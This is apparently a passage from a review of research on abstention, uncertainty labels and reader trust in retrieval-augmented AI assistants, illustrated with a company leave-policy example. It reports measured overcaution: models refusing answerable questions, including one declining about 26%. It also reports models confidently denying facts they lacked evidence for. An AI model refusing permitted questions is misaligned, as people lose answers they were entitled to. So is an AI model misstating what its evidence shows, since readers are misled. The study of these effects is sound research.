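| Warning in the prompt | May change it | Accuracy on the same questions with and without the warning, counting corrected and spoiled answers separately |
| Refusal | Removes it | Coverage, accuracy among the answers given, and the number of right answers withheld |

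In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, labelling and refusing both give a selective accuracy of 96%, but refusing withholds 180 right answers and 70 wrong ones that a label would leave on the screen. For a warning, the net change in accuracy doesn't show how many answers were corrected and how many were made wrong. A net gain of two right answers per hundred could mean that the warning corrected two wrong answers, or that it corrected twelve and made ten right ones wrong.

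### Judging whether the passages are sufficient

A system that refuses when evidence is missing needs a test for missing evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard definition, which is that a question and its passages have sufficient context if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the passages. A rater can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so it can be used on live questions.

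The definition doesn't require the passages to be true, but it excludes passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory unless they also contain the information needed to choose between the possible answers. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about him taking the train from Paris to Marseille settles it. The five passages about leave are therefore sufficient only if they show which policy is in force, for example by including the dates. If every retrieved passage comes from the old policy, the context is sufficient but the answer is wrong.

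Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. For the refusal experiments, Joren and colleagues used a cheaper rater called FLAMe, which scored 88%. FLAMe accepts only short inputs, so they split the retrieved text into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole as sufficient if any piece was. This shortcut could miss the conflict in the leave question, because if the two policies fall into different pieces, each piece looks sufficient.

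Refusing every question with insufficient context would be too strict, because leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. In other cases, the passages provided one step of a multi-step answer and the model filled in the rest.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A logistic regression predicts the risk of error from the two, and the system refuses to answer when that risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of its answers that were right by 2% to 10%. The gain exceeded 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when the system answered about 70% of questions. Gemma 27B showed no gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts. Only 18.4% of Gemma's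 answers there were right, and the sufficiency label had a weight of zero in the regression.

Models trained on examples whose answer was "I don't know" often gave more right answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

### How retrieval changes refusal rates

The best-known result from Joren and colleagues is that adding passages made models refuse less:

| Model | Refused without retrieval | Refused with retrieval |
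|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

They suggest that any context, relevant or not, may make a model more confident. Some of the fall is welcome, though, because retrieval makes more questions answerable. These rates combine answerable and unanswerable questions, so they do not show how much of the fall was harmful.

A newer benchmark, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), separates the two. It has 1,000 questions written from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*, and systems can search only the pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Those pages contain the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern features documented later, so the right response is to report that the information is missing.

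The result was nearly the opposite of what the 2024 figures suggest. The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. In 38 of them, a single search significantly raised the share of unanswerable questions to which the model responded that it lacked the answer. One example suggests that the retrieved passages helped by making it clear what information was missing. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Gemma 4 31B replied that the retrieved text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

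More retrieval undid part of this gain. In one version, the model could request up to two more searches when it judged its passages insufficient. Correct refusals fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Fetching ten passages instead of five also reduced correct refusals, as did adding query rewriting and reranking together. A system that widens its search after a failed check may therefore become less likely to refuse when it should, even if the wider search finds nothing useful.

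Thakur and colleagues classify some negative replies as premise denials rather than refusals. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 32B answered the same question by stating that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would give 0 points, when it actually gives 4. An assistant makes the same mistake if it replies "there is no carry-over rule" when its passages don't mention one, and an employee could lose several days of leave as a result. Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better at reporting that information was missing.

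Current models also differ greatly in how readily they refuse. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that they could decline to answer. When the right option was present, the rate of declining ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Replacing the right option with a wrong one raised the rate by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models. Designers who switch models should therefore measure the refusal rate again.

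A model that abstains when sources conflict can also refuse questions it has enough information to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction and abstained in every task with contradictory evidence, while many other models relied on a single source. But Claude also refused about 26% of the tasks for which it had enough information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

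### Telling a model to abstain

The simplest way to get a model to refuse is to ask it to in the prompt. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on three-part questions for which the reference material covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, when the material covers only the first two.

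Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. These rates fell to 0% and 6% with one added sentence instructing the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover. Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts the material did cover. This is a single-author pilot with 30 cases, but the effect is too large to attribute to chance.

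The instruction works much less well when a passage is false. Setiawan, whose results on planted names came up earlier, tested the same questions under four conditions, each with five passages:

| Condition | Passages | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All five slots hold passages linked to the answer, with repeats | Answer |
| Degraded | Three such slots and two on-topic passages without the answer | Answer |
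| Missing | Five on-topic passages without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One passage edited to support a wrong answer, and four without any answer | Abstain |

He compared five policies. Three differ only in the prompt: no mention of abstaining, an explicit instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient, and an instruction to reason about sufficiency first. In the other two, the system uses the explicit instruction and then asks the model the same question without passages. If the model answers from memory with at least 50% stated confidence, the system abstains under one policy if that answer differs from the answer given with passages, and under the other if a natural language inference model finds that any passage contradicts it.

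| Policy | Answered, supportive passages | Answered, one false passage |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| Reasoning first | 78.5% | 37.8% |
| Comparison with memory | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| Contradiction check | 54.7% | 14.0% |

The explicit instruction lowered both rates. With supportive passages, it turned 378 answers into refusals, and 46% of those answers had been right. Reasoning before answering added little. The comparison with memory blocked most answers based on the false passage, but it also refused half of the questions the model could answer correctly under the plain instruction. The contradiction check refused fewer of them, 31%, and gives the best separation between the two columns. But it fails when the model's memory and the false passage agree on a wrong answer. With Llama on Natural Questions, none of the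 answers it let through in the misleading condition was correct.

Neither memory-based policy would help with the leave question, because both fall back on the plain instruction when the model has no confident answer of its own. For example, Phi-4-mini declined 95% of HotpotQA questions when it had no passages, so the two policies blocked almost nothing extra.

The misleading condition also differs from the leave question because only one of its passages supports any answer. Setiawan did not test cases where several passages support competing answers.

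His three models have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, and he ran them in compressed form on short English questions. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to larger models, but the good results with missing evidence seem to carry over, since Mohammadi found the same with a commercial model.

There is less evidence on false passages. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o three passages for each of 100 questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4o lost 57% of the answers it had got right without passages when all three were false, and 38% when the passages came from a search of Wikipedia for the right answer, so false content accounts for roughly 19 points of the loss. GPT-4o is an old model, but the problem doesn't depend on model size. Instructing a model to check whether the passages are sufficient cannot catch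 a passage that is sufficient but false, and a larger model can do better only if it has learned something that contradicts the passage.

### Warning a model about its evidence

A runtime check could also put its result in the prompt, such as "These passages scored almost the same as others that were left out, so treat them with caution." Most tests of prompts that encourage doubt use the same instruction for every question. Setiawan describes work by Su and colleagues (2024), who tried three prompting strategies against planted passages. Telling the model to be sceptical helped capable models, but the benefit depended on how well the model could reason. Yigit-Sert's prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted, but false passages still misled them. She did not run the same test without that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

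A standing instruction gives the model no information about which questions are risky. An experiment in *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving this information, because the added text differs for each question. The benchmark measures the accuracy and uncertainty of retrieval systems on eight datasets, including medical claims, code and mathematics. Open questions were converted into multiple choice so that the model's uncertainty could be measured from the probabilities of a few options.

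They measure it by conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a set of options:

1. On questions with known answers, calculate 1 − p for the right option, where p is the probability that the model gave it.
2. Set the threshold so that about 90% of these values fall at or below it.
3. On a new question, keep every option whose 1 − p is within the threshold.

If new questions resemble the old ones, the set contains the right option about 90% of the time. Its size measures uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the four options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The set keeps options with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so its size is 2. Nguyen and colleagues average this size with the size of a second set, which is built by adding up the probabilities from the most likely option downwards.

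The set does tend to grow when retrieval gets worse. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones lowered ordinary RAG's accuracy on claims from dialogues from 72% to 47% and raised the average set size from 2.05 to 2.36 out of three options. But set size depends only on the model's probabilities, so a false passage could shrink the set by raising the probability of a wrong answer.

Retrieving more documents had mixed effects on accuracy in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, although they conclude that it improves neither accuracy nor certainty. They raised the number of documents from 10 to 500 in three systems. The clearest harm was in olympiad mathematics, where accuracy fell from 40% to 24% with HyDE, a system that searches with a passage the model has made up to answer the question. On a set of general questions, accuracy rose slightly in the two stronger systems, and on simple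 coding tasks it changed by at most 2 points. One of the three systems, Fusion, cut the combined documents to 4,000 tokens before passing them on, so its results mostly show how a larger search changes which documents rank highest, not how a model performs when given 500 documents.

For the confidence experiment, Llama 3.1 8B first answered each question normally. It then received the same question and passages again, together with the probability it had given to each option. In a second version, the researchers swapped the highest probability with a lower one, so that the numbers favoured the wrong option whenever the model had been right. Averaging the published accuracies over the eight datasets gives:

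| System | Normal prompt | Shown its own confidence | Shown swapped confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 62.9% | 61.8% | 58.0% |
| Fusion | 63.0% | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| HyDE | 62.5% | 62.4% | 56.9% |
| RAT | 56.1% | 45.1% | 44.8% |

Showing accurate confidence scores to most systems left their accuracy almost unchanged, but RAT, which revises its reasoning step by step with new searches, lost 11 points. The scores did affect uncertainty. In ordinary RAG, the average set grew from 2.42 to 2.81 options. Swapped scores lowered accuracy by about 5 points in the other three systems, even though the passages had not changed.

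These scores still differ from a retrieval warning about a narrow margin, which would not favour any answer. They point to a particular option, usually the one the model had already chosen, so it is unsurprising that the model usually chose it again. But the swapped scores show that a model can give weight to a number in its prompt at the expense of its evidence, and a false alarm from a runtime check might have a similar effect.

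A direct test would compare answers to the same questions under three conditions: no warning, a warning when the check fails, and the same warning on an equal number of randomly chosen questions. The random warnings are needed because any warning might make a model refuse more often. The check's result would have been useful to the model only if the targeted warnings did better than the random ones.

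### Designing a label

A label avoids these side effects because it is never part of the model's input. Designers have to decide how much text the label covers, what produces it and whether it includes a reason.

Suppose the leave assistant writes three claims: unused leave carries over, the limit is five days, and employees must apply by December. The passages conflict only on the limit. Labelling just that claim would mark the actual problem without casting doubt on the other two, as a label on the whole answer would. But labelling individual claims is harder to build, because the system has to split the answer into claims, match each to its passages and test it. Each claim tested also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags 20% of correct claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with three correct claims has a 49% chance of at least one false label (1 − 0.8³).

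Small exaggerations are the hardest errors for a claim-level check to find. In Mohammadi's tests, they made up most of the errors that remained after the instruction to stay within the material. For example, the material stated that most programmes require a score of 6.5, but the answer was "the score needed is 6.5". The measured error rate depends on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged an added claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% of the same answers. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand and agreed with the two judges on 20 and 22 of them.

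A standard measure can also produce the wrong labels. RAGAS faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the context supports. Mohammadi applied it to 20 answers, and it marked every one as containing something unsupported, including five he considered clean. It counted advice, simple arithmetic and the sentence "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements. A label based on faithfulness scores would mark a correct admission of ignorance as speculative.

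The system can compute the label in code, from a margin or a conflict test, or the model can write it in the answer. A label written by the model can be more specific, but it depends on the same passages that may have misled the model. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of wrong answers from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average when they were based on three false passages than when they were based on the Wikipedia passages, so the latter must have averaged below 0.4. Some of the Wikipedia-based answers were probably refusals, since she counted any reply without the correct fact as wrong. Even so, GPT-4o largely stopped hedging when all the evidence was false, which is when a reader would most need it to hedge.

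Models can also leave out a label that the prompt asks for. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), researchers instructed three models to abstain on 100 questions without evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 of the questions. With a gate in code that blocks the answer whatever the model writes, all three abstained on 98% to 100% of the questions. This suggests that code enforces a decision more reliably than an instruction in the prompt, but because every question called for a refusal, the test does not show whether the gate can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

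A hedge in the text is also not equivalent to a label. Mohammadi counts "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim, because the reader still receives X. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), about a retrieval assistant for repairing large industrial systems, recommends clearly separating retrieved content from content the model inferred. This design advice comes from experience with the assistant, not from a test of labels.

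If the label includes a reason, the wording should go no further than the check that produced it:

| Failed check | Wording that the result supports | Conclusion that it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary margin | "Other passages matched your question almost as well." | The answer is probably wrong. |
| Conflict between passages | "Company documents give two limits: five days and ten days." | The more frequent number is right. |
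| Sufficiency | "The documents found do not fully answer this question." | The answer is false, or no such rule exists. |

Code can fill in fixed sentences like these without another model call. The sentence about the two limits is the most useful one for the leave question, because the employee can see from it what to look up.

### Capping stated confidence

Some systems show a confidence figure with each answer. If the model states 95% but its evidence is unstable, the system could cap the figure at the level the retrieval supports:

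displayed confidence = min(c, r)

Here c is the model's stated confidence, and r is the share of right answers among past questions with a similar retrieval signal. None of the experiments described so far tested such a cap, but simple arithmetic shows when it would help.

Capping the model's confidence at r helps when that confidence is uninformative but does harm when it is accurate. For example, if 60 of 100 past answers with a narrow margin were right, r is 60%. If the model gave a confidence of 95% for all of them, the cap corrects the figure to 60%. But if it gave 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 were right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 were right, its figures were already accurate. The cap would lower the 90% to 60% and leave the 30% unchanged, so the displayed confidence would average 45% for answers that are right 60% of the time.

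It also assumes that an answer can be no better than its retrieved evidence, which the many right answers with insufficient context contradict.

A regression on both signals, like the one Joren and colleagues used to decide on refusals, avoids both problems. It can learn from past answers how much weight to give each signal, and it can raise the displayed figure as well as lower it. Either figure should stay out of the prompt. If the model receives it and writes a new answer, the label becomes a warning, and designers have to test whether it changes right answers into wrong ones.

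## What uncertainty labels do to the people who read them

An uncertainty label doesn't change the answer, so it can help only by changing what the reader does next. Suppose the leave assistant uses the old policy and tells an employee that ten days carry over, with a note that the evidence is uncertain. She may trust the answer less but still plan a holiday around it. Or she may call human resources, learn the right number and trust the assistant more than before because the warning was useful.

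### Trust, agreement, checking and accuracy

Experiments on labels measure four outcomes, which do not always move together:

| Outcome | Usual measure | For the leave question |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | A rating on a scale | How reliable the employee says the answer is |
| Agreement | The share of final answers that match the system's | Whether she plans on ten days |
| Checking | Clicks on links and searches elsewhere | Whether she opens the policy |
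| Accuracy of the final decision | The share of final answers that are right | Whether she ends up with the right number |

Reliance is what people do with an answer, such as agreeing with it or checking it, while trust is an attitude they report. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers who use an AI decision aid, gives one reason the two can differ. A driver may trust the aid in general but decide not to rely on it when the situation looks unusually uncertain.

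Less trust is a gain only if people reject wrong answers more than right ones. Take the 250 flagged answers from the earlier example, of which 180 are right and 70 are wrong. Suppose each one answers a yes-or-no question, so a reader who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. With invented acceptance rates, the results might be:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
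|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 90% | 90% | 169 of 250 |
| A label that lowers acceptance equally | 70% | 70% | 147 of 250 |
| A label that lowers it mostly for wrong answers | 85% | 50% | 188 of 250 |

The equal drop makes decisions worse because most of the flagged answers are right. In general, if w is the share of labelled answers that are wrong, and the label lowers acceptance by y points for wrong answers and x points for right ones, the accuracy of decisions changes by

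w × y − (1 − w) × x

In this example w is 28%, so y has to be more than 2.6 times x for the label to help. When half the answers are wrong, as in two of the main experiments on readers, y only has to be larger than x. A label that helped in either experiment could still do harm in a system that is usually right.

Checking makes the trade-off less severe, because a reader who doubts a right answer, looks it up and then accepts it loses only some time. Checking also matters more for open questions, because an employee who rejects "ten days" without checking still doesn't know how many days carry over.

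### First-person and impersonal wording

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of expressing uncertainty in words. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance when the model was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

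A label that a program fills in might read "Other passages matched your question almost as well." This is impersonal and leaves readers to work out why they should care. "I found two limits in the company's documents and I'm not sure which one applies" might have more effect. That is only a guess, because the first-person phrase Kim and colleagues tested was also plainer than the one they compared it with, and plainness may account for part of the difference they found.

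*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives reliance rates for a much longer list of phrases, including these:

| Phrase before the answer | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty certain" mean nearly the same, yet their rates differ by 28 points. Some of that gap may be chance, because there were probably only about 25 judgements per phrase, as the 4-point steps between rates suggest. But chance cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

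A phrase that lowers reliance to 4% has almost the same effect as a refusal. If most labelled answers are right, a designer would want a milder phrase, or one that directs the reader to a source.

### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

A label can cover a whole answer or only part of it. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this distinction with 192 people in the United States. Most had university degrees, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, had written in advance. Half of those answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google from a panel on the same page.

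The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four groups:

- One group saw no information about uncertainty.
- One saw a red bar with the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer.
- One saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- One saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

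The results were not what a designer would hope for:

| Display | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, the only significant change in agreement. Agreement rose almost equally for right answers (5.9 points) and wrong ones (5.6 points), so the shading did not improve decisions. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people. That seems plausible, since a sentence with two shaded words also has many unshaded ones, which readers may assume have been verified. A low word probability can also simply mean that another word would have fitted equally well.

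The bar for the whole answer moved agreement in the wrong direction for both kinds of answer, but these differences could be due to chance. None of the displays significantly changed final accuracy, the time people took or their confidence in the model's answers. But the bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 on a five-point scale to 4.09 with the bar and 3.96 with the diagram.

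The diagram also led people to check outside sources less often. They opened links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain, because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers in the diagram group are 11.8% and 20.4%, both much lower than the overall 31.8%.

Villavicencio and colleagues interpret this as a risk because the diagram replaces outside checks. But people with the diagram may have skipped searches they did not need. They searched for 33.9% of the wrong answers, about the same as the overall rate without a display, but for only 15.7% of the right ones. The link clicks fit this interpretation less well because they were low for both right and wrong answers.

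The experiment had 48 people per group, enough to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of agreement but not a small effect. The displays covered different amounts of text, but each also used its own method of estimating uncertainty and its own graphic, so the result for steps may be due to the diagram rather than the amount of text covered.

The uncertainty estimates were also poor, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct the model's overconfidence. Better estimates might have led to better decisions. But most of the signals that a retrieval check can use before the model answers are also weak, so this part of the experiment is fairly realistic.

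These results are a reason to test whether labelling only the disputed limit makes the leave assistant's other claims look more certain than they are.

### A warning that the sources disagree

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording closest to a label for unstable retrieval. Each of 5,151 US adults, all regular users of generative AI, saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The answer was about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Some people saw a confidence label or percentage, some saw source icons, and some saw source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed. For the drug, the low-confidence version included the words "not all the sources I checked agree on this information".

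The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels at random, so the labels contained no information about whether an answer was right. People rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The labels therefore changed ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. The effect of the label was about the same for right and wrong answers.

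This effect is much weaker than that of the phrases in *Relying on the Unreliable*, although the two measures are not directly comparable. One likely reason is that people have much more to judge in a full answer than in a phrase. Many people could have solved the physics problem themselves.

The format of the confidence indicator made little difference. People gave slightly higher trust ratings to labels in words than to percentages (by 0.13 standard deviations), and many comparisons with the version without an indicator showed no difference. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer mattered. Among those who had seen an indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong.

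Trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, so Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. Such indicators protect the system's reputation, but they also mark more right answers as uncertain, so the trade-off in readers' decisions remains.

Their interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29 help explain why confidence figures have such limited effects. Some took "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A sentence such as "Company documents give two limits: five days and ten days" is less likely to cause this confusion because it states the problem.

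Ratings of a screenshot are weak evidence of how people would make decisions. Participants in this experiment did not have to act on an answer, and they could not open the source icons in the picture.

### Lower trust in AI search

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. They rated each answer on five scales, including accuracy and completeness, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

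People trusted the same text less when researchers presented it as written by generative AI than when they presented it as ordinary search results.

Some participants saw highlighting that marked how confident the model was. One version marked only low-confidence text, in orange, and another also marked high-confidence text, in green. Both kinds of highlighting lowered trust and willingness to share. Perhaps any highlighting reminds people that the answer could be wrong, in which case adding green marks would not restore the trust that orange ones remove.

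The experiment did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it cannot show whether the highlighting lowered trust by making people more discerning or only more suspicious. Li and Aral find that people with more trust in AI search clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. A label that lowers trust might therefore make people read more carefully, but this correlation does not prove it.

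### Citations raise trust, even when they are useless

Most RAG answers come with citations, which also affect readers. Li and Aral gave some participants answers with reference links, which increased their trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was just as large when the links were broken, invented or otherwise invalid.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) went further in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* by making some citations random. They asked 303 people to each enter ten questions of their own on a website, which returned GPT-4 answers cut to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five. Some saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw citations to pages the system had found for earlier participants' questions.

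People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small, since the test statistic implies that the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The test also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

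Readers could hardly notice that a citation was random unless they looked at it, because each appeared as a bracketed number and showed its web address only when they hovered over it. People looked at a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. Those who did gave lower trust ratings, perhaps because they found a poor source, or perhaps because people look when they already have doubts.

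Self-reported rates of checking are higher. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Both figures can be true, since someone who checks one answer in ten does check some of the time. The survey therefore isn't evidence that readers will open the links next to a label.

### When sources improve decisions

Sources can increase people's trust in answers without leading them to make more mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional system called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable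 sources, or with both.

The first two columns of the table give the share of people who agreed with Theta. The last two calculate how many final answers would be right if Theta were wrong half the time, as in the experiment, or only a tenth of the time:

| Answer came with | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Decisions right, half wrong | Decisions right, a tenth wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
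| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased readers' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and a label should be selective in the same way. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

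Sources alone work best when half the answers are wrong, but sources with an explanation work best when a tenth are wrong. This calculation assumes that people would agree with a more accurate system at the same rates, which may not be true. It still shows that the best design depends on how often the system is wrong.

Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions, as they did in this experiment. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, but they agreed with it less often. If researchers had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that sources make people more gullible.

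Much of the benefit probably came from the minority who opened the sources. People did so in 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 people never did. When the answer shown was wrong and came with sources, 37.0% of those who opened a source gave the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. Some of that gap may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. The sources were mostly accurate, but 63% of those who opened one still gave the wrong answer.

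### Contradictions that readers can notice

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers were internally inconsistent. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. 69.7% of people agreed with the wrong answer when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

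Kim and colleagues suggest detecting such contradictions automatically and highlighting them for users. This is encouraging for a label that shows a conflict between passages, but the evidence is weak. The contradictions occurred by chance on three questions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the result. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment could not measure how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

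Readers could also settle these contradictions themselves, for example by comparing 213 million with 430 million to see that Brazil has about half the population. A reader who sees "five days" and "ten days" cannot settle the leave question without also knowing which policy is newer.

### A label beside citations

In a typical RAG answer, an uncertainty label usually lowers the reader's trust, while a citation raises it. Warren and colleagues tested a version of this combination by showing one group source icons with a sentence about confidence. The difference between high and low confidence was not significantly larger or smaller in this group than in the groups without source icons. A low-confidence sentence shown next to sources can therefore still have an effect, at least on people's ratings.

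In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, every group saw answers that contained links. People with the diagram opened fewer of them, so adding a label to a cited answer does not guarantee that readers will use the citations more.

Citing fewer passages when retrieval is unstable would probably not convey doubt to readers, because Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with one citation as much as answers with five.

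Opening a source also helps only if the source is more accurate than the answer. If the leave assistant cites the old policy for "ten days", an employee who opens it will find "ten days" in an official company document and would become more confident in the wrong number. The sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were real and mostly accurate, so their results do not cover this case. Catching such errors is one of the main reasons to have a retrieval check.

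The label should therefore direct the reader to whatever would resolve the doubt. For the leave question, it could show the two conflicting sentences with the date of each policy and a link to it. Several people interviewed by Warren and colleagues preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts take less effort to check. No one has tested whether such a label would help readers choose the right policy more often.

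### Scrutiny in real conversations

People in experiments know that someone is watching, and they often have a search tool in front of them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations, together with the user's next message. Users had either shared these conversations publicly or agreed to their collection.

A language model classified each follow-up message as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). It left out exchanges with no claim to check. Of the remaining 368,644 messages, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

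People responded only slightly differently when an answer expressed uncertainty. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher (for example, 11 checks for every 70 acceptances instead of 10), and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, expressed uncertainty was associated with 8% more checking and 14% less challenging, relative to accepting.

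These associations do not establish cause, because models tend to express doubt about harder questions, which users may be more inclined to check anyway. Biswas and Lin control for the topic and several other differences between conversations, but not for difficulty. The model's sorting of messages is also imperfect. One person reviewed a sample of those it had labelled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many such messages it had missed.

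The small associations are broadly consistent with the small effects on ratings in the large experiment by Warren and colleagues. They are not directly comparable with the link clicks and searches that other experiments recorded, because the conversation records do not include clicks. An employee who opened the policy without mentioning it and then moved on to another question would count as accepting the answer.

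The users in these records also rarely had a link to follow. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Users of a company assistant that links every answer to a document can check answers more easily, so they may respond differently to a warning.

The effect of a label may depend as much on the user as on the label itself. In conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Labels could be redundant for these users, while those who accept nearly every answer may not react to labels.

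### Labels that appear often

Readers may stop noticing a label they see every day. The experiments were too short to measure this, because Villavicencio and colleagues showed each person eight answers, Ding and colleagues showed ten, and Warren and colleagues showed one.

The concern that readers will become habituated to uncertainty labels comes mainly from experience with other alarms, such as hospital monitors and browser security warnings. People tend to pay less attention to alarms that go off often and are usually false. That experience is a reason for caution, but designers cannot use it to work out how many labels are too many, because ignoring a monitor has very different consequences from ignoring a note under an answer.

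Retrieval labels could appear often, since the check in the earlier example flags a quarter of all answers. An employee who looks up ten flagged answers and finds about seven correct has a sensible reason to stop looking them up.

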